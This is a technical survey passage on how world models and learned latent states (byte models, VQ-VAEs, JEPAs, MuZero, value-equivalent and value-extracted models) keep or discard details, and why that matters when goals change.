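Models that read bytes are a natural control. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte and token models at five sizes, from 200 million to 3 billion parameters, on about the same amount of text. The byte models scored at least 99% on CUTE at every size, while the token models' scores rose from 70% to 81%.

The byte models had other advantages. They performed several steps of computation for each token's worth of text, and their training used two techniques that the token models' training didn't. With equal total computation, the token models predicted text better. The gap on CUTE is large enough that much of it is probably due to tokens, but we can't tell exactly how much from this experiment.

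Many recent byte models save computation by grouping bytes into word-like chunks and doing most of their processing on the chunks. Edman and Fraser (2026) found in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* that this brings the difficulty back. They trained 12-layer models on ordinary text and then on CUTE tasks alone. A pure byte model scored 94%, a token model 35.5%, and a model that used word-sized chunks in ten of its layers scored zero. Letting those ten layers pass information between individual bytes again raised the score to 64%. In models twice as deep, most of the chunked designs passed 90%, so size may make up for much of the loss.

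A model doesn't learn to spell just by reading bytes. *Bolmo* (2025) describes converting Olmo 3, a token model, into a byte model. The model's CUTE score rose from 56.9 to 78.6. But Olmo 3 reached 72.9 with the same extra training and no conversion, so about three-quarters of the gain came from the training, which included generated exercises on letters. Without such exercises, the byte models didn't learn this in the short time they trained.

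Byte models also develop their own units. Wang and colleagues trained a byte model and had it copy a string of words with the spaces removed. Its middle layers drew mostly on positions near the ends of words. The researchers then averaged the bytes into chunks of about four in seven of the model's 28 layers, without retraining it, and its performance on other tasks barely changed. The same averaging badly hurt a token model's performance. The byte model had apparently learned to gather information into chunks, while its other layers could still work with single bytes.

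### Rules about characters, digits and languages

Because tokens lose no information about the text, a program can decode them and check any rule about characters exactly. If a reward depends on keeping a message under 280 characters, the program can count the characters. No program could check the box crusher's latent state for cats, because that state contains no information about them.

The model can still find it hard to follow the rule. One task in SubTokenTest was to hide part of each phone, card or identity number in a text, for instance by replacing the middle digits of a phone number with asterisks. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.93 out of 1 at choosing which numbers to mask, but it masked them exactly as instructed only 54% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so 96% of the time. V3 evidently understood what the rule was for but had trouble applying it to the digits.

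A reward learned from examples might have the same problem. Under Llama's grouping, 1000000 becomes 100|000|0 and 10000000 becomes 100|000|00, so a payment and one ten times larger differ only in their last token. Dutulescu and colleagues cite models that judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, and a similar mistake could lead a reward model to approve a dose above the limit. None of these studies trained a reward model, so how often this would happen is unknown. When a rule depends on comparing numbers, it seems safer to use ordinary code for the comparison.

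Lesci and colleagues cite earlier work showing that text in languages with little training data tends to take more tokens. Suppose a reward subtracts 0.01 per token to discourage long answers, and the same answer takes 100 tokens in English and 300 in Amharic. The penalty is 1 in English and 3 in Amharic, so training would push the model towards shorter answers in Amharic. Lesci and colleagues also suggest that splitting text into more tokens makes a model less likely to write in such languages at all, but they measured the effect only in English.

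Splitting text into smaller tokens can help a model with rules about letters. Edman and Fraser note that ordinary token models score close to 100% on letter tasks in Amharic when the prompt includes a few examples, even though they were trained on very little Amharic. The models' tokenizers probably have no merges for the Amharic script, so the models process it byte by byte.

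## Image codes: when the part that matters is too small to be kept

Decoding an image code usually produces only an approximation of the image, whereas text tokens decode to the original text. A visual world model stores a frame in far less space than its pixels take up, so it has to discard some detail. Which details it discards depends largely on how its training measures errors.

### From pixels to codes

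Many visual world models use a VQ-VAE. Like an ordinary VAE, it has an encoder and trains a decoder to redraw the image. But its encoder produces a grid of vectors, and it replaces each one with the nearest entry in a learned list of vectors, called a codebook. It stores only that entry's number, or code. Another network, often a transformer, learns to predict the next frame's codes from earlier codes and actions.

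*Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model of this kind that represents each frame with 64 codes, each chosen from a codebook of 512 entries. Each code takes 9 bits, so a frame takes 576 bits. The original frame, 63 by 63 pixels with three colour channels at 8 bits each, takes 95,256 bits, about 165 times as many.

The usual training loss is the squared difference between the original pixels xᵢ and the redrawn ones x̂ᵢ:

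loss = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Suppose a frame of 64 by 64 pixels shows a white ball (value 1) on a black background (value 0), and the ball is 2 by 2 pixels. It covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels, about 0.1%, so leaving it out gives a summed squared error of 4. Drawing the ball but getting every pixel's brightness wrong by only 1/32 gives the same error, because 4,096 × (1/32)² = 4.

Knowing roughly where the ball is barely reduces the loss. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of 100 separate places, the best guess under squared error is to fill all of them with 1% grey, which lowers the expected loss only from 4 to 3.96.

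The ball's share of the pixels is only part of the explanation, though. Against a background that never changes, the decoder soon gets everything else right, and the ball may then account for most of the remaining error. Whether the model encodes it depends on how heavily the training objective penalizes encoded information relative to pixel error. In an ordinary VAE whose designers assume pixel noise with a standard deviation of 1, drawing the ball improves the log-probability by ½ × 4 = 2 nats. The ball has 63 × 63 = 3,969 possible positions, so if all are equally likely, encoding the exact one adds a penalty of ln 3,969 ≈ 8.3 nats, and the model scores better without the ball. If the designers assume noise of 0.1, the gain is 200 nats and the model scores better with it. The designers could easily choose either setting without considering its effect on the ball.

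### Playing Pong through a decoder

An early demonstration came from Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained autoencoders on screens from Atari games, then had agents that could already play the games do so while seeing only the redrawn frames. These are average scores over 20 runs:

| What the agent saw | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
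|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Frames redrawn by a standard VAE | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Frames redrawn with errors weighted by importance to the agent | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| The same, with training to match the agent's outputs as well | 14 | 109 | 31 |

A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so the standard VAE made a clearly winning agent lose. Rupprecht and colleagues explain that the VAE mostly ignored the ball because one small object contributes little to the training loss.

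Their first remedy multiplies each pixel's error by how strongly the agent's choice of action depends on that pixel. In the 64-by-64 example, each ball pixel would need about 114 times the weight of any other pixel for the ball to make up 10% of the total. The second remedy penalises redrawn frames that change the agent's outputs. Together, the two remedies restored the Pong score but recovered less than half of the Q*bert score.

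Both remedies need an agent that already plays the game, so the code depends on what that agent has learned to respond to. In the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers' agent usually died because it hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, and the weights were concentrated on the submarine and nearby enemies. The oxygen gauge still appeared in the generated pictures, but a code weighted this way could easily lose something that a better agent would need.

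### DIAMOND and the flickering enemy

Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, extended the argument to world models, most of which predicted discrete codes at the time. Their system, DIAMOND, generates the next frame directly as pixels, without a codebook. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in a few steps.

Two world models, DIAMOND and IRIS, were trained on the same recordings. IRIS uses a VQ-VAE, and in its imagined version of the game Asterix, an enemy became a reward in one frame, an enemy again in the next, and then a reward again. In Road Runner, it drew the small blue dots that earn points inconsistently from frame to frame. DIAMOND's frames had none of these faults. Only a few pixels were wrong in IRIS's frames, but an agent that trains on them gets contradictory signals about what to avoid.

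The Atari 100k benchmark allows about two hours of play in each of 26 games. On Asterix, DIAMOND scored 3,699 and IRIS scored 854. On Road Runner, DIAMOND scored 20,673 and IRIS scored 9,615. DIAMOND's average across the games was 1.46 times the human score, a record at the time for agents trained entirely inside a world model.

The case against discrete codes is weaker than these games suggest. DIAMOND did much worse than IRIS on some other games, such as Demon Attack (288 against 2,034). Its average score, ignoring the best and worst quarters of the results, was 0.641, close to the 0.636 of STORM, which uses discrete latents. Small details evidently matter in some games, but this comparison can't show whether IRIS lost them when it encoded the enemy or when it predicted the code for the next frame.

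World models that work in pixels also lose information. Alonso and colleagues also trained DIAMOND on the shooting game Counter-Strike. The model keeps only the last few frames in memory, so when a player walks up to a wall and loses sight of the surroundings, it may generate a different weapon or a new area of the map.

### Codes that keep more

Dedieu and colleagues kept discrete codes but assigned them differently. They gave each square its own code in Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game whose screen is a 9-by-9 grid of squares, each 7 pixels wide. This raised the agent's reward from 43.4% to 58.9% of the maximum. A 2-by-2-pixel object fills 8% of a square, and the code for that square no longer has to represent the rest of the screen.

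They then replaced the learned codebook with a list of actual patches. A new patch gets the code of the nearest one on the list, unless the squared distance between them exceeds 0.75, in which case the system adds the new patch to the list. Reward rose to 65.0%, and a change in how the model predicts codes raised it to 67.4%, slightly above the 65.0% that human experts scored on a nearly identical game.

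This rule lets us work out in advance which differences the code will miss. If a black patch is on the list and a small grey object appears in it as one mid-grey pixel, the squared distance between the two patches is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so they share a code. A small change in lighting that shifts every colour value in a patch by 0.1 gives a larger squared distance, 147 × 0.01 = 1.47, so the same scene needs a new code.

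The results don't isolate the effect of keeping detail. Dedieu and colleagues attribute the patch list's benefit mainly to stability, because each code's meaning stays fixed during training. The method also suits this game's grid. Reward fell to 57.3% with patches 5 pixels wide and to 45.6% with patches 9 pixels wide. It fell to 21.2% when the world model had to predict the patches' continuous pixel values instead of codes, so abandoning discrete codes doesn't always help.

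Continuous codes can still preserve small details. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, used a plain VAE that stores each Atari frame as 512 numbers. Besides comparing the pixels of the original and redrawn frames, its training used a perceptual loss, which compares the features a pretrained image network extracts from them. The redrawn frames kept the tiny eggs in Alien, the exact positions of broken bricks in Breakout, and the subtle difference between things to collect and things to avoid in Asterix. Agents trained entirely inside the resulting world models closed a median of 77% of the gap between random play and the expert whose recordings the models had learned from.

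That expert was trained for up to 100 million steps, so the figure isn't comparable with DIAMOND's. Kim also judged the details by eye and didn't test the model without the perceptual loss. Still, the study suggests that using a VAE doesn't inevitably lose the Pong ball. The 2019 model had 100 latent numbers and a different loss function, and either could explain why it lost the ball.

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) takes the opposite approach and makes the model reconstruct less. It modifies DreamerV3, a widely used world model that learns by reconstructing whole frames. TaskSense divides a frame into 8 by 8 blocks, dims the ones it predicts are unimportant, and encodes and reconstructs only the dimmed version. One part of the loss rewards dimming as much as possible. Another trains the model to infer the agent's action from the change between two frames, so the model has to keep whatever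 the agent's actions affect.

When a random video frame replaced the background at every step, TaskSense averaged 490 points over six movement tasks, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. With plain backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 averaged 777. Islam and Huber describe the plain-background result as matching DreamerV3, although on one task, making a two-legged figure run, TaskSense scored 474 and DreamerV3 scored 724. On the running cheetah task, TaskSense focused on the legs and suppressed the torso.

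Islam and Huber acknowledge that they treat "relevant to the task" and "useful for identifying the action" as the same thing. A pedestrian crossing the road does not reveal whether the driver has just braked, so the action loss does little to train the model to attend to the pedestrian. TaskSense also uses its previous latent state to select which blocks to dim before it encodes the new frame, so something unexpected may appear in a block it has already dimmed.

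### Predicting without redrawing

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, has no decoder. The encoder f turns the current frame x and a later frame y into latent states, and a predictor g tries to get from the first to the second, given the action a:

loss = ‖g(f(x), a) − f(y)‖²

As Kim explains in a paper on latent state design, a JEPA trains its latent state to keep what helps predict another latent state and to discard what nothing can predict. A pixel loss penalizes errors in every leaf on a windy tree, whereas a JEPA can leave the leaves out of f(y) and so doesn't have to predict them. An object's size in pixels also matters less, because a ball with its own latent coordinate can count as much as the whole background.

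But the loss doesn't require the encoder to give the ball a coordinate, because the encoder also produces the target. Zhu's constant encoder would bring this loss to zero. Developers prevent this with penalties that force latent states to vary from image to image, but the penalties don't specify what the states should vary with.

Suppose a latent state has room for one number, scaled to a variance of 1. It could record the wallpaper, which differs between recordings but never changes within one, or the position of a ball, which the predictor can forecast with a correlation of 0.95. The prediction error is 0 for the wallpaper and 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10 for the ball, so the loss is lower when the state records the wallpaper. Real latent states have room for more numbers, but the loss is still lower when they record whatever is easier to predict.

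*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) found this effect on a toy dataset. The models ignored unpredictable noise well but failed when the images contained features that stayed constant, even with plenty of data and tuning. The paper suggests that a model trained on dashcam videos might follow the clouds instead of the traffic. *H-JEPA* (2026) points out that the earlier argument showed only that an encoder that records only the background can reach zero loss, and argues that training favors such an encoder. It adds that objects that move predictably, such as a clock or a fan, have the same advantage as a still background. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) reports a similar failure in two related architectures that learn by distinguishing matching pairs of observations from mismatched ones.

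The effects of actions can also get lost. In *AVL-JEPA*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied LeWM, the single-vector JEPA from the slot experiments. For pairs of possible actions in a navigation task, they compared the difference between the predicted latent changes with the difference between the physical results. The rank correlation was only 0.35. Their remedy, like TaskSense, trains the model to recover the action from the change in latent state, but also uses slightly noisy training images. The correlation rose to 0.53. In a block-pushing task with noise added to the images, the success rate rose from 15.3% to 81.5%.

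Qiao and colleagues also note that the loss allows a JEPA to merge two situations if they lead to the same predictions under every action in the training data. If no robot in the data ever tips a glass, the loss doesn't require the encoder to distinguish a full glass from an empty one. A planner that later evaluates tipping the glass may then be unable to distinguish them either.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frozen in a Frame* that speed is missing because the target f(y) in these world models encodes a single frame, and a sharp still picture of a moving ball looks the same whichever way the ball is going. They trained linear probes on the released LeWM models for four benchmarks. The probes recovered positions almost perfectly (R² of about 0.95) but did no better than chance on velocities, even when given three frames in a row. One of the benchmarks damps motion so heavily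 that speed hardly matters there, which may be why nobody had worried about the gap.

This limits the goals that a user can set with a picture. If the cost function measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of a goal picture, it gives the same value to a cart that stops at the target and one that passes through it at full speed. Zhang and colleagues added a second code, computed from the differences between successive frames. On tasks that required stopping at a goal, this reduced the final distance from the goal by 55% for a pendulum and 64% for a cart balancing a pole, compared with a model that had the same memory but no motion code. An autoencoder that encodes each frame separately would also fail to capture motion, so the problem comes from encoding single frames, not from the lack of a decoder.

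The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a probing study, which found that training on prediction, not reconstruction, made video models' latent states relevant to actions. The failures above therefore don't show that reconstruction is better overall.

### The loss comes before the goal

Three kinds of training loss can each lead a model to leave out a child who runs into the road far ahead of a car, because none of them measures how much the child matters. At that distance the child covers only a few pixels, so reconstructing the child barely lowers a pixel loss. Children change direction without warning, so a JEPA may lower its loss by leaving the child out. The car's actions don't move the child, so including the child doesn't lower a loss based on identifying those actions.

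Engineers often train the encoder before anyone has said what the system should avoid. If the encoder has dropped the child, the latent state lacks the information that a penalty for hitting children needs, as with the penalty for crushing cats. Weighting the loss can prevent this, as it did for the Pong ball, but someone has to know in advance what to weight more heavily.

Recordings of skilled behaviour can supply some of that knowledge. In *Visual Token Routing*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) trained a computer-use agent to discard the parts of each screenshot that don't help it predict the next recorded action. It matched the version that discarded nothing, with 2.5 times fewer image tokens on one set of desktop tasks and 5.8 times fewer in video games. In Minecraft, it kept the opponent and the falling health counter and dropped the field around them. When typing a file name in front of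 a playing video, it kept the file name and dropped the video.

A similar loss applied to driving would probably keep the child if the recorded drivers had braked for children, but it would still drop whatever those drivers had ignored. Likewise, if a user later asked the computer agent about the video, the agent would have discarded most of it. It would still have an occasional still from the video, because Aggarwal and Welleck's system keeps every tenth screenshot whole.

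## Models that keep only what predicts reward

A reward can measure how important a detail is, which pixel losses do not. If a self-driving car loses 1,000 points for hitting a child, a latent state that has to predict the car's future points must represent the child, however few pixels the child covers. It can leave out the clouds, which never affect the score. But the training reward then determines which details the model keeps, and a later goal may depend on details it left out.

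### When a model counts as correct

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward a system can expect from there, with each further step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Many programs estimate values by repeating a calculation called a Bellman update. Given a current estimate v, it computes

new v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

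where the policy picks the action a and the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′. A state is worth the next reward plus the discounted worth of wherever the action leads.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) defines two models as value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and functions v, if they produce the same Bellman update for every policy and function in the set. A model can therefore be wrong about which state an action leads to and still count as correct, as long as each of those functions gives the predicted state the same value as the real one.

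*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The best achievable value of a place d steps from the goal is γᵈ, so places equally far from the goal have equal values.

A robot stands at a fork in a corridor, with a kitchen to the left and a nursery to the right. In each room a charger is three steps ahead, and stepping back returns the robot to the fork. The robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a charger and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, each room is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. A model that swaps the rooms, predicting that left leads to the nursery and right to the kitchen, gives the same Bellman updates for these values as a correct model under every policy, and it plans equally good routes to a charger.

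Adding the values for a second goal, reaching the nursery, rules out the swapped model. The nursery is worth 1 and the kitchen, two steps away, is worth 0.9² = 0.81, so the swapped model now gives the wrong update at the fork and no longer counts as correct. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can shrink the set of value-equivalent models but never enlarge it, and that only the true model can remain once all policies and all functions are included. Adding a function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones does not shrink the set.

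"The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" argues that because a model has limited capacity, it should represent what planning will use and leave out the rest. The paper also proves that the usual method, which fits a model to observed transitions, can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the class of models being searched contains one.

The follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires only that a model give each policy its correct value under the actual reward. Many wrong models meet this requirement even when it covers every policy, and the best plan in any of them is also the best plan in the real environment. One model of a grid world gave every policy its correct value even though it made many diagonal moves that the real environment doesn't allow. If part of the state never affects value, such as the background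 of an image, the model can have that part behave in any way. Checking a model on more policies therefore won't necessarily recover the information that a single reward leaves out.

### MuZero's three targets

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is the best-known system of this kind. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes its three parts. The first turns past observations into a latent state. The second takes a latent state and an action, and predicts a reward and the next latent state. The third takes a latent state and predicts which move to play and how much the position is worth. To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of possible futures inside this model.

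Training runs the model for five steps along a recorded sequence of actions and adds up the errors:

loss = Σₖ (reward errorₖ + value errorₖ + policy errorₖ) + a penalty on large weights

The reward target is the reward observed in the game. The value target in board games is the final result. In Atari games, it combines the real rewards from the next few steps with an estimate of the value after them. The policy target is the move probabilities produced by the search.

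No term in the training loss compares a latent state with an observation or with the true state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the transition function has no explicit target. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

In the house, this loss is just as low if the kitchen and the nursery share one latent state. In most mazes, fewer places can share a state, because the best moves from two places equally far from the goal may differ, and merging those places would raise the policy error.

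MuZero played Go, chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules built in, and it set a record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for learning to reach goals from recorded data, still uses the same principle. It treats two predicted states as equivalent if they have the same value for the goal.

The latent state may still keep details that the loss doesn't require. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with an added decoder that reconstructs the observation from the latent state. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku, the decoder reconstructed the stones accurately for familiar positions, as one might expect, since any stone can affect who wins. In Breakout, it failed to reconstruct the ball. The agent still scored about 359, compared with 383 for an agent trained without the decoder, so it presumably tracked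 the ball in a form that the decoder didn't recover. The decoder's loss also influenced the latent states, so these reconstructions don't show how much an ordinary MuZero retains.

### A second task

Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested in small simulated worlds what happens when the task changes. They distinguish two kinds of representation. A value-predictive one keeps enough to give the values of one particular policy. A reward-predictive one keeps enough to predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions:

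E[rₜ | s, a₁, …, aₜ] = gₜ(φ(s), a₁, …, aₜ)

Here gₜ is some function of the latent state φ(s) and the actions. The definition does not depend on a policy, so it also covers behaviour that would do poorly on the first task.

The researchers compressed the first world, a grid of 100 cells, into 50 latent states. Grouping cells by their optimal values on Task A put two corners in the same state. Those corners needed different moves on Task B, and an agent restricted to those latent states failed to finish within 5,000 steps. Grouping adjacent cells, which is approximately reward-predictive, preserved the agent's rough position, and the agent finished quickly.

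The result was similar when a program learned both representations from data. An agent using the value-predictive representation failed on Task B in almost every trial. With the reward-predictive one, the agent often found a near-optimal route of at most 22 steps, and it needed less data than an agent that learned Task B without compressing the grid.

A representation learned only to predict reward can also discard information that a later task needs. Lehnert and Littman found this with a simulated combination lock that had three dials with five digits each, giving 125 states. During training the right dial spun at random and never affected the reward, so 25 latent states were enough. On a new lock with a different combination and a reversed left dial, an agent with the learned representation did almost as well as one with a representation designed by hand. On another lock, where the right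 dial mattered and the middle one spun at random, the agent with the learned representation did worse than one with no compression.

The nursery has the same problem as the right dial. Any sequence of actions earns the same reward whether it starts in the kitchen or the nursery, so even a reward-predictive representation can merge the two rooms. Lehnert and Littman used two tiny worlds and deliberately froze the representation before the second task. A system that could retrain its encoder could learn to separate states it had merged.

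### Planning with unfamiliar actions

A latent state can contain everything a new goal needs even though the model's dynamics are wrong in the states that goal leads to. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues examined this problem using Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and Breakout. They trained 20 or 30 agents for each task, then compared the actual rewards from sequences of actions with the rewards the model predicted.

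Predictions for an agent's own behaviour were nearly exact over short horizons. Errors grew as the horizon lengthened and as a sequence became less likely under the agent's policy. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a model from early in training made very inaccurate predictions for the better policies that the same agent learned later.

MuZero's search normally favours moves that the policy network rates highly. He et al. removed this guidance and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so the search depended on the model alone. The search did much worse in Cart Pole than the same search with a perfect simulator, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. They conclude that the policy network normally keeps the search in regions where the model is accurate.

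He et al. kept the reward fixed, but their results suggest that changing it would be difficult. A new goal will often require actions that the old policy rarely took, and the model is least accurate for those. MuZero's policy and value networks also depend on the old goal, and replacing only the reward predictor would not remove that dependence. The policy network would still propose moves that used to lead to high reward, and the value network would still score the end of each imagined sequence by the old reward.

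These findings come from three environments and from MuZero's original loss, to which many later systems add other terms. Grimm and colleagues (2021) tried to improve the model by also training it on the values of stored past policies, which raised the median Atari score slightly.

### Recovering the world from values

Training an agent on many goals might lead it to represent things that training on one goal leaves out. Letcher and colleagues studied agents without an explicit world model. Each learns a function Q(s, a, g), the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following its policy for goal g.

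Let M(s′, g) be the reward for arriving in s′ plus the discounted value from there on. If P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, then

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g)

where the sum runs over possible next states. Q-learning, a standard method, adjusts Q to fit the environment. Letcher and colleagues' method, P-learning, keeps Q, the policy and the rewards fixed and adjusts P until the two sides agree. It takes no further samples from the environment.

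With finitely many states and goals, M is a matrix with a row for each goal and a column for each next state. For each state and action, the equation becomes MP = Q. P-learning starts from a guess P₀ and repeats the step

Pₙ₊₁ = Pₙ − α Mᵀ(MPₙ − Q)

The bracket is the current error and α is the step size. If α is small enough, this converges to

P∞ = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

Here I is the identity matrix and M⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which substitutes for the inverse and exists for every matrix. The first term is the part of the dynamics that the agent's values determine. The second term is the part of the initial guess that those values do not constrain.

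At the fork, the action "left" leads to the kitchen with probability p or the nursery with probability q. For the charger goal, both entries of M are 0.729, and so is Q. The only equation is 0.729p + 0.729q = 0.729, and the first term of the formula splits the probability evenly, as (0.5, 0.5). If the guess P₀ was (0.8, 0.2), the leftover term is (0.3, −0.3), and the two terms add up to (0.8, 0.2), the same as the guess.

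The nursery goal adds a row to M, with 0.81 for the kitchen and 1 for the nursery. Left leads to the kitchen, so Q for this goal is 0.81. The two equations p + q = 1 and 0.81p + q = 0.81 have only one solution, p = 1 for the kitchen and q = 0 for the nursery. The leftover term is now zero, and P-learning reaches this solution from any starting guess.

### How many goals are enough?

Letcher and colleagues prove that exact values determine the dynamics under these conditions:

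| Environment | Goals that suffice | Kind of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, one outcome per action | 1 | Almost any |
| Finite, random outcomes | As many as there are states | Almost any |
| Finite, at most N outcomes per action | N − 1 with a known list of outcomes, otherwise 2N − 1 | Almost any |
| Continuous, one outcome per action | A large finite number | Falls off smoothly with distance from the goal |
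| Continuous, one outcome per action | Goals covering the whole space | All or nothing |
| Continuous, random outcomes | A whole region of goals | Falls off smoothly with distance from the goal |

The last row holds only if the agent follows the same policy whatever the goal.

In the first row, "almost any" means that a reward function drawn at random would give every place a slightly different value, so the value of an action would identify its destination. A reward of 1 at a charger and 0 everywhere else is an exception, as in the house, where one goal left the rooms indistinguishable, but people often write rewards like this.

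In some environments with random outcomes, the values for a single goal don't determine the dynamics, whatever the goal's reward. Letcher and colleagues construct such environments with four or more states, where the dynamics remain undetermined even when the values are known for every policy and every discount factor. This fits with the 2021 finding that wrong models can give every policy the right value.

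### FourRooms and Reacher

The experiments needed fewer goals than the theory requires. In FourRooms, a grid with 68 open cells, the researchers trained agents on some goals, extracted a world model from the agents' values, and used it to plan for two new goals. Each new goal was to reach a cell while avoiding "unsafe" cells, which end the attempt with no reward.

| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Reward on the new goals |
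|---|---|---|
| Moves always succeed | 1 | Optimal |
| Half of all moves veer to one side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Four cells teleport the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The researchers made the task easier in the first two versions. In the first, they subtracted a random amount from the reward for each cell, which breaks ties like the one between the kitchen and the nursery. In the second, they restricted the model to moves that end in the same cell or a neighbouring one. That leaves at most five probabilities, which sum to 1, so four goals give enough equations to determine them.

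The third result is more surprising, because 20 goals give only 20 equations for up to 68 probabilities. One likely reason for the result is that probabilities can't be negative, which rules out many solutions when most moves have a single outcome.

In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, agents trained on four goals, each a position for the fingertip. Letcher and colleagues then planned inside the extracted model for three other goals: a fingertip position twice as far from the centre, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint velocities. The plans were close to optimal on all three. No training reward had depended directly on velocity, but velocity affects when the fingertip will arrive, so accurate values have to depend on it. Across 42 network sizes, agents that did better on their training goals nearly always yielded more accurate models (a rank correlation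 of −0.98 between reward and model error).

The extracted Reacher model had a normalised error of only 0.00012, compared with 0.57 for the agent's values. Part of this accuracy may come from P₀, the model's starting guess that the state barely changes from one moment to the next, which is nearly true over short steps. The successful plans are better evidence for the method, because they require a model of what the actions do.

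In MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way up a hill, the researchers trained one agent on four position goals and another on four velocity goals. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. This suggests that agents with different goals can learn much the same thing, but the researchers used the same extraction method for both, which could also explain the error the models share.

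### What the values cannot restore

Lehnert and Littman's results are compatible with Letcher and colleagues' because the two studies gave their agents different inputs. Agents in Reacher received the joint angles and velocities directly, with no frozen encoder discarding any of them first. P-learning models how a given list of variables changes. If an encoder trained only on chargers had merged the kitchen and the nursery, P-learning could recover transitions between the remaining latent states but couldn't separate the rooms again. Letcher and colleagues also exclude partially observed environments and haven't tested the method on very large environments.

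A model's inputs can include a variable that doesn't affect any training goal. Suppose the box crusher's inputs record whether a box holds a cat, but no goal depends on cats, even indirectly. The columns of M for a box with a cat and a box without one are then identical, however many goals there are, so how the model treats the cat depends entirely on the initial guess. Velocity in Reacher was different because it affected the fingertip's position, which the goals rewarded.

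The variety of the training goals matters more than their number. A model can keep a distinction that no goal rewards directly if it helps predict something that a goal does reward. But the model can lose information about side effects that never influence success, and the things people later want to forbid are often side effects.

### Changing the goal after training

Suppose the robot's owners decide, after training, that it must stay out of the nursery while the baby sleeps. If its latent state merges the rooms, they first have to retrain the encoder, as with the box crusher and its cats. If the latent state distinguishes the rooms, they can keep the encoder but still have to replace the value and policy predictions for the old goal. The robot may also need new experience of the routes it used to avoid.

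Preparing for such corrections means training the system on more goals than it will pursue, which can be done without making it pursue the extra ones. In single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning, a method Letcher and colleagues mention, the agent acts on one goal while a separate part of it, the critic, learns how well that behaviour would serve every other goal. If the environment is finite and the critic's values are exact, they always determine the environment's dynamics. The robot's critic could learn to predict visits to the nursery before anyone decided whether to reward or forbid them.

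Adding goals gives up some of the efficiency that motivated value equivalence, since the model must use capacity for things its present task doesn't need. Someone also has to choose the extra goals. In a small grid, making every state a goal avoids this choice. In a large environment, people would have to select some, and they could overlook the same things they overlooked when they wrote the first reward.

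Another approach is to learn before any reward is available. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes VISR, which first learns features and skills, then uses a brief exposure to a new task's reward to infer how that task weights the features. VISR therefore doesn't depend on one early goal, but it selects features according to what the agent can control. It might not learn a feature for a sleeping baby, because the robot's actions don't determine whether the baby is there.

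Letcher and colleagues hope that extracted world models will help people audit agents and repurpose those trained on a badly specified reward. Their Reacher result supports repurposing, since the values learned for four positions were enough to plan for velocities. But the extraction works equally well for a harmful new goal, so an agent's training goals can be a poor guide to what someone could make it do.

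## Carrying a goal over to a new world model

An old world model can sometimes be used to pursue a new goal, as when the models extracted from Reacher agents were used to plan for joint velocities that no training goal had rewarded. The reverse problem is to keep an old goal when the world model changes. Engineers retrain encoders, add sensors and replace whole networks, and an agent that keeps learning may revise its own model. A goal that refers to states of the old model may then refer to nothing in the new one.

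De Blanc (2011) tried to resolve this ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its model derives temperature from the movement of atoms. If quantum physics replaces that model, the new one may not include atoms at all. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives the agent as precise a goal as possible, which is to maximise the amount of diamond, counted as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Even this definition needs a model with carbon atoms in it, and whoever writes the goal may not know what the world is ultimately made of. *Embedded Agency* adds that an agent needs models at several levels, from tables and chairs downwards, and that these don't match perfectly and may contradict each other.

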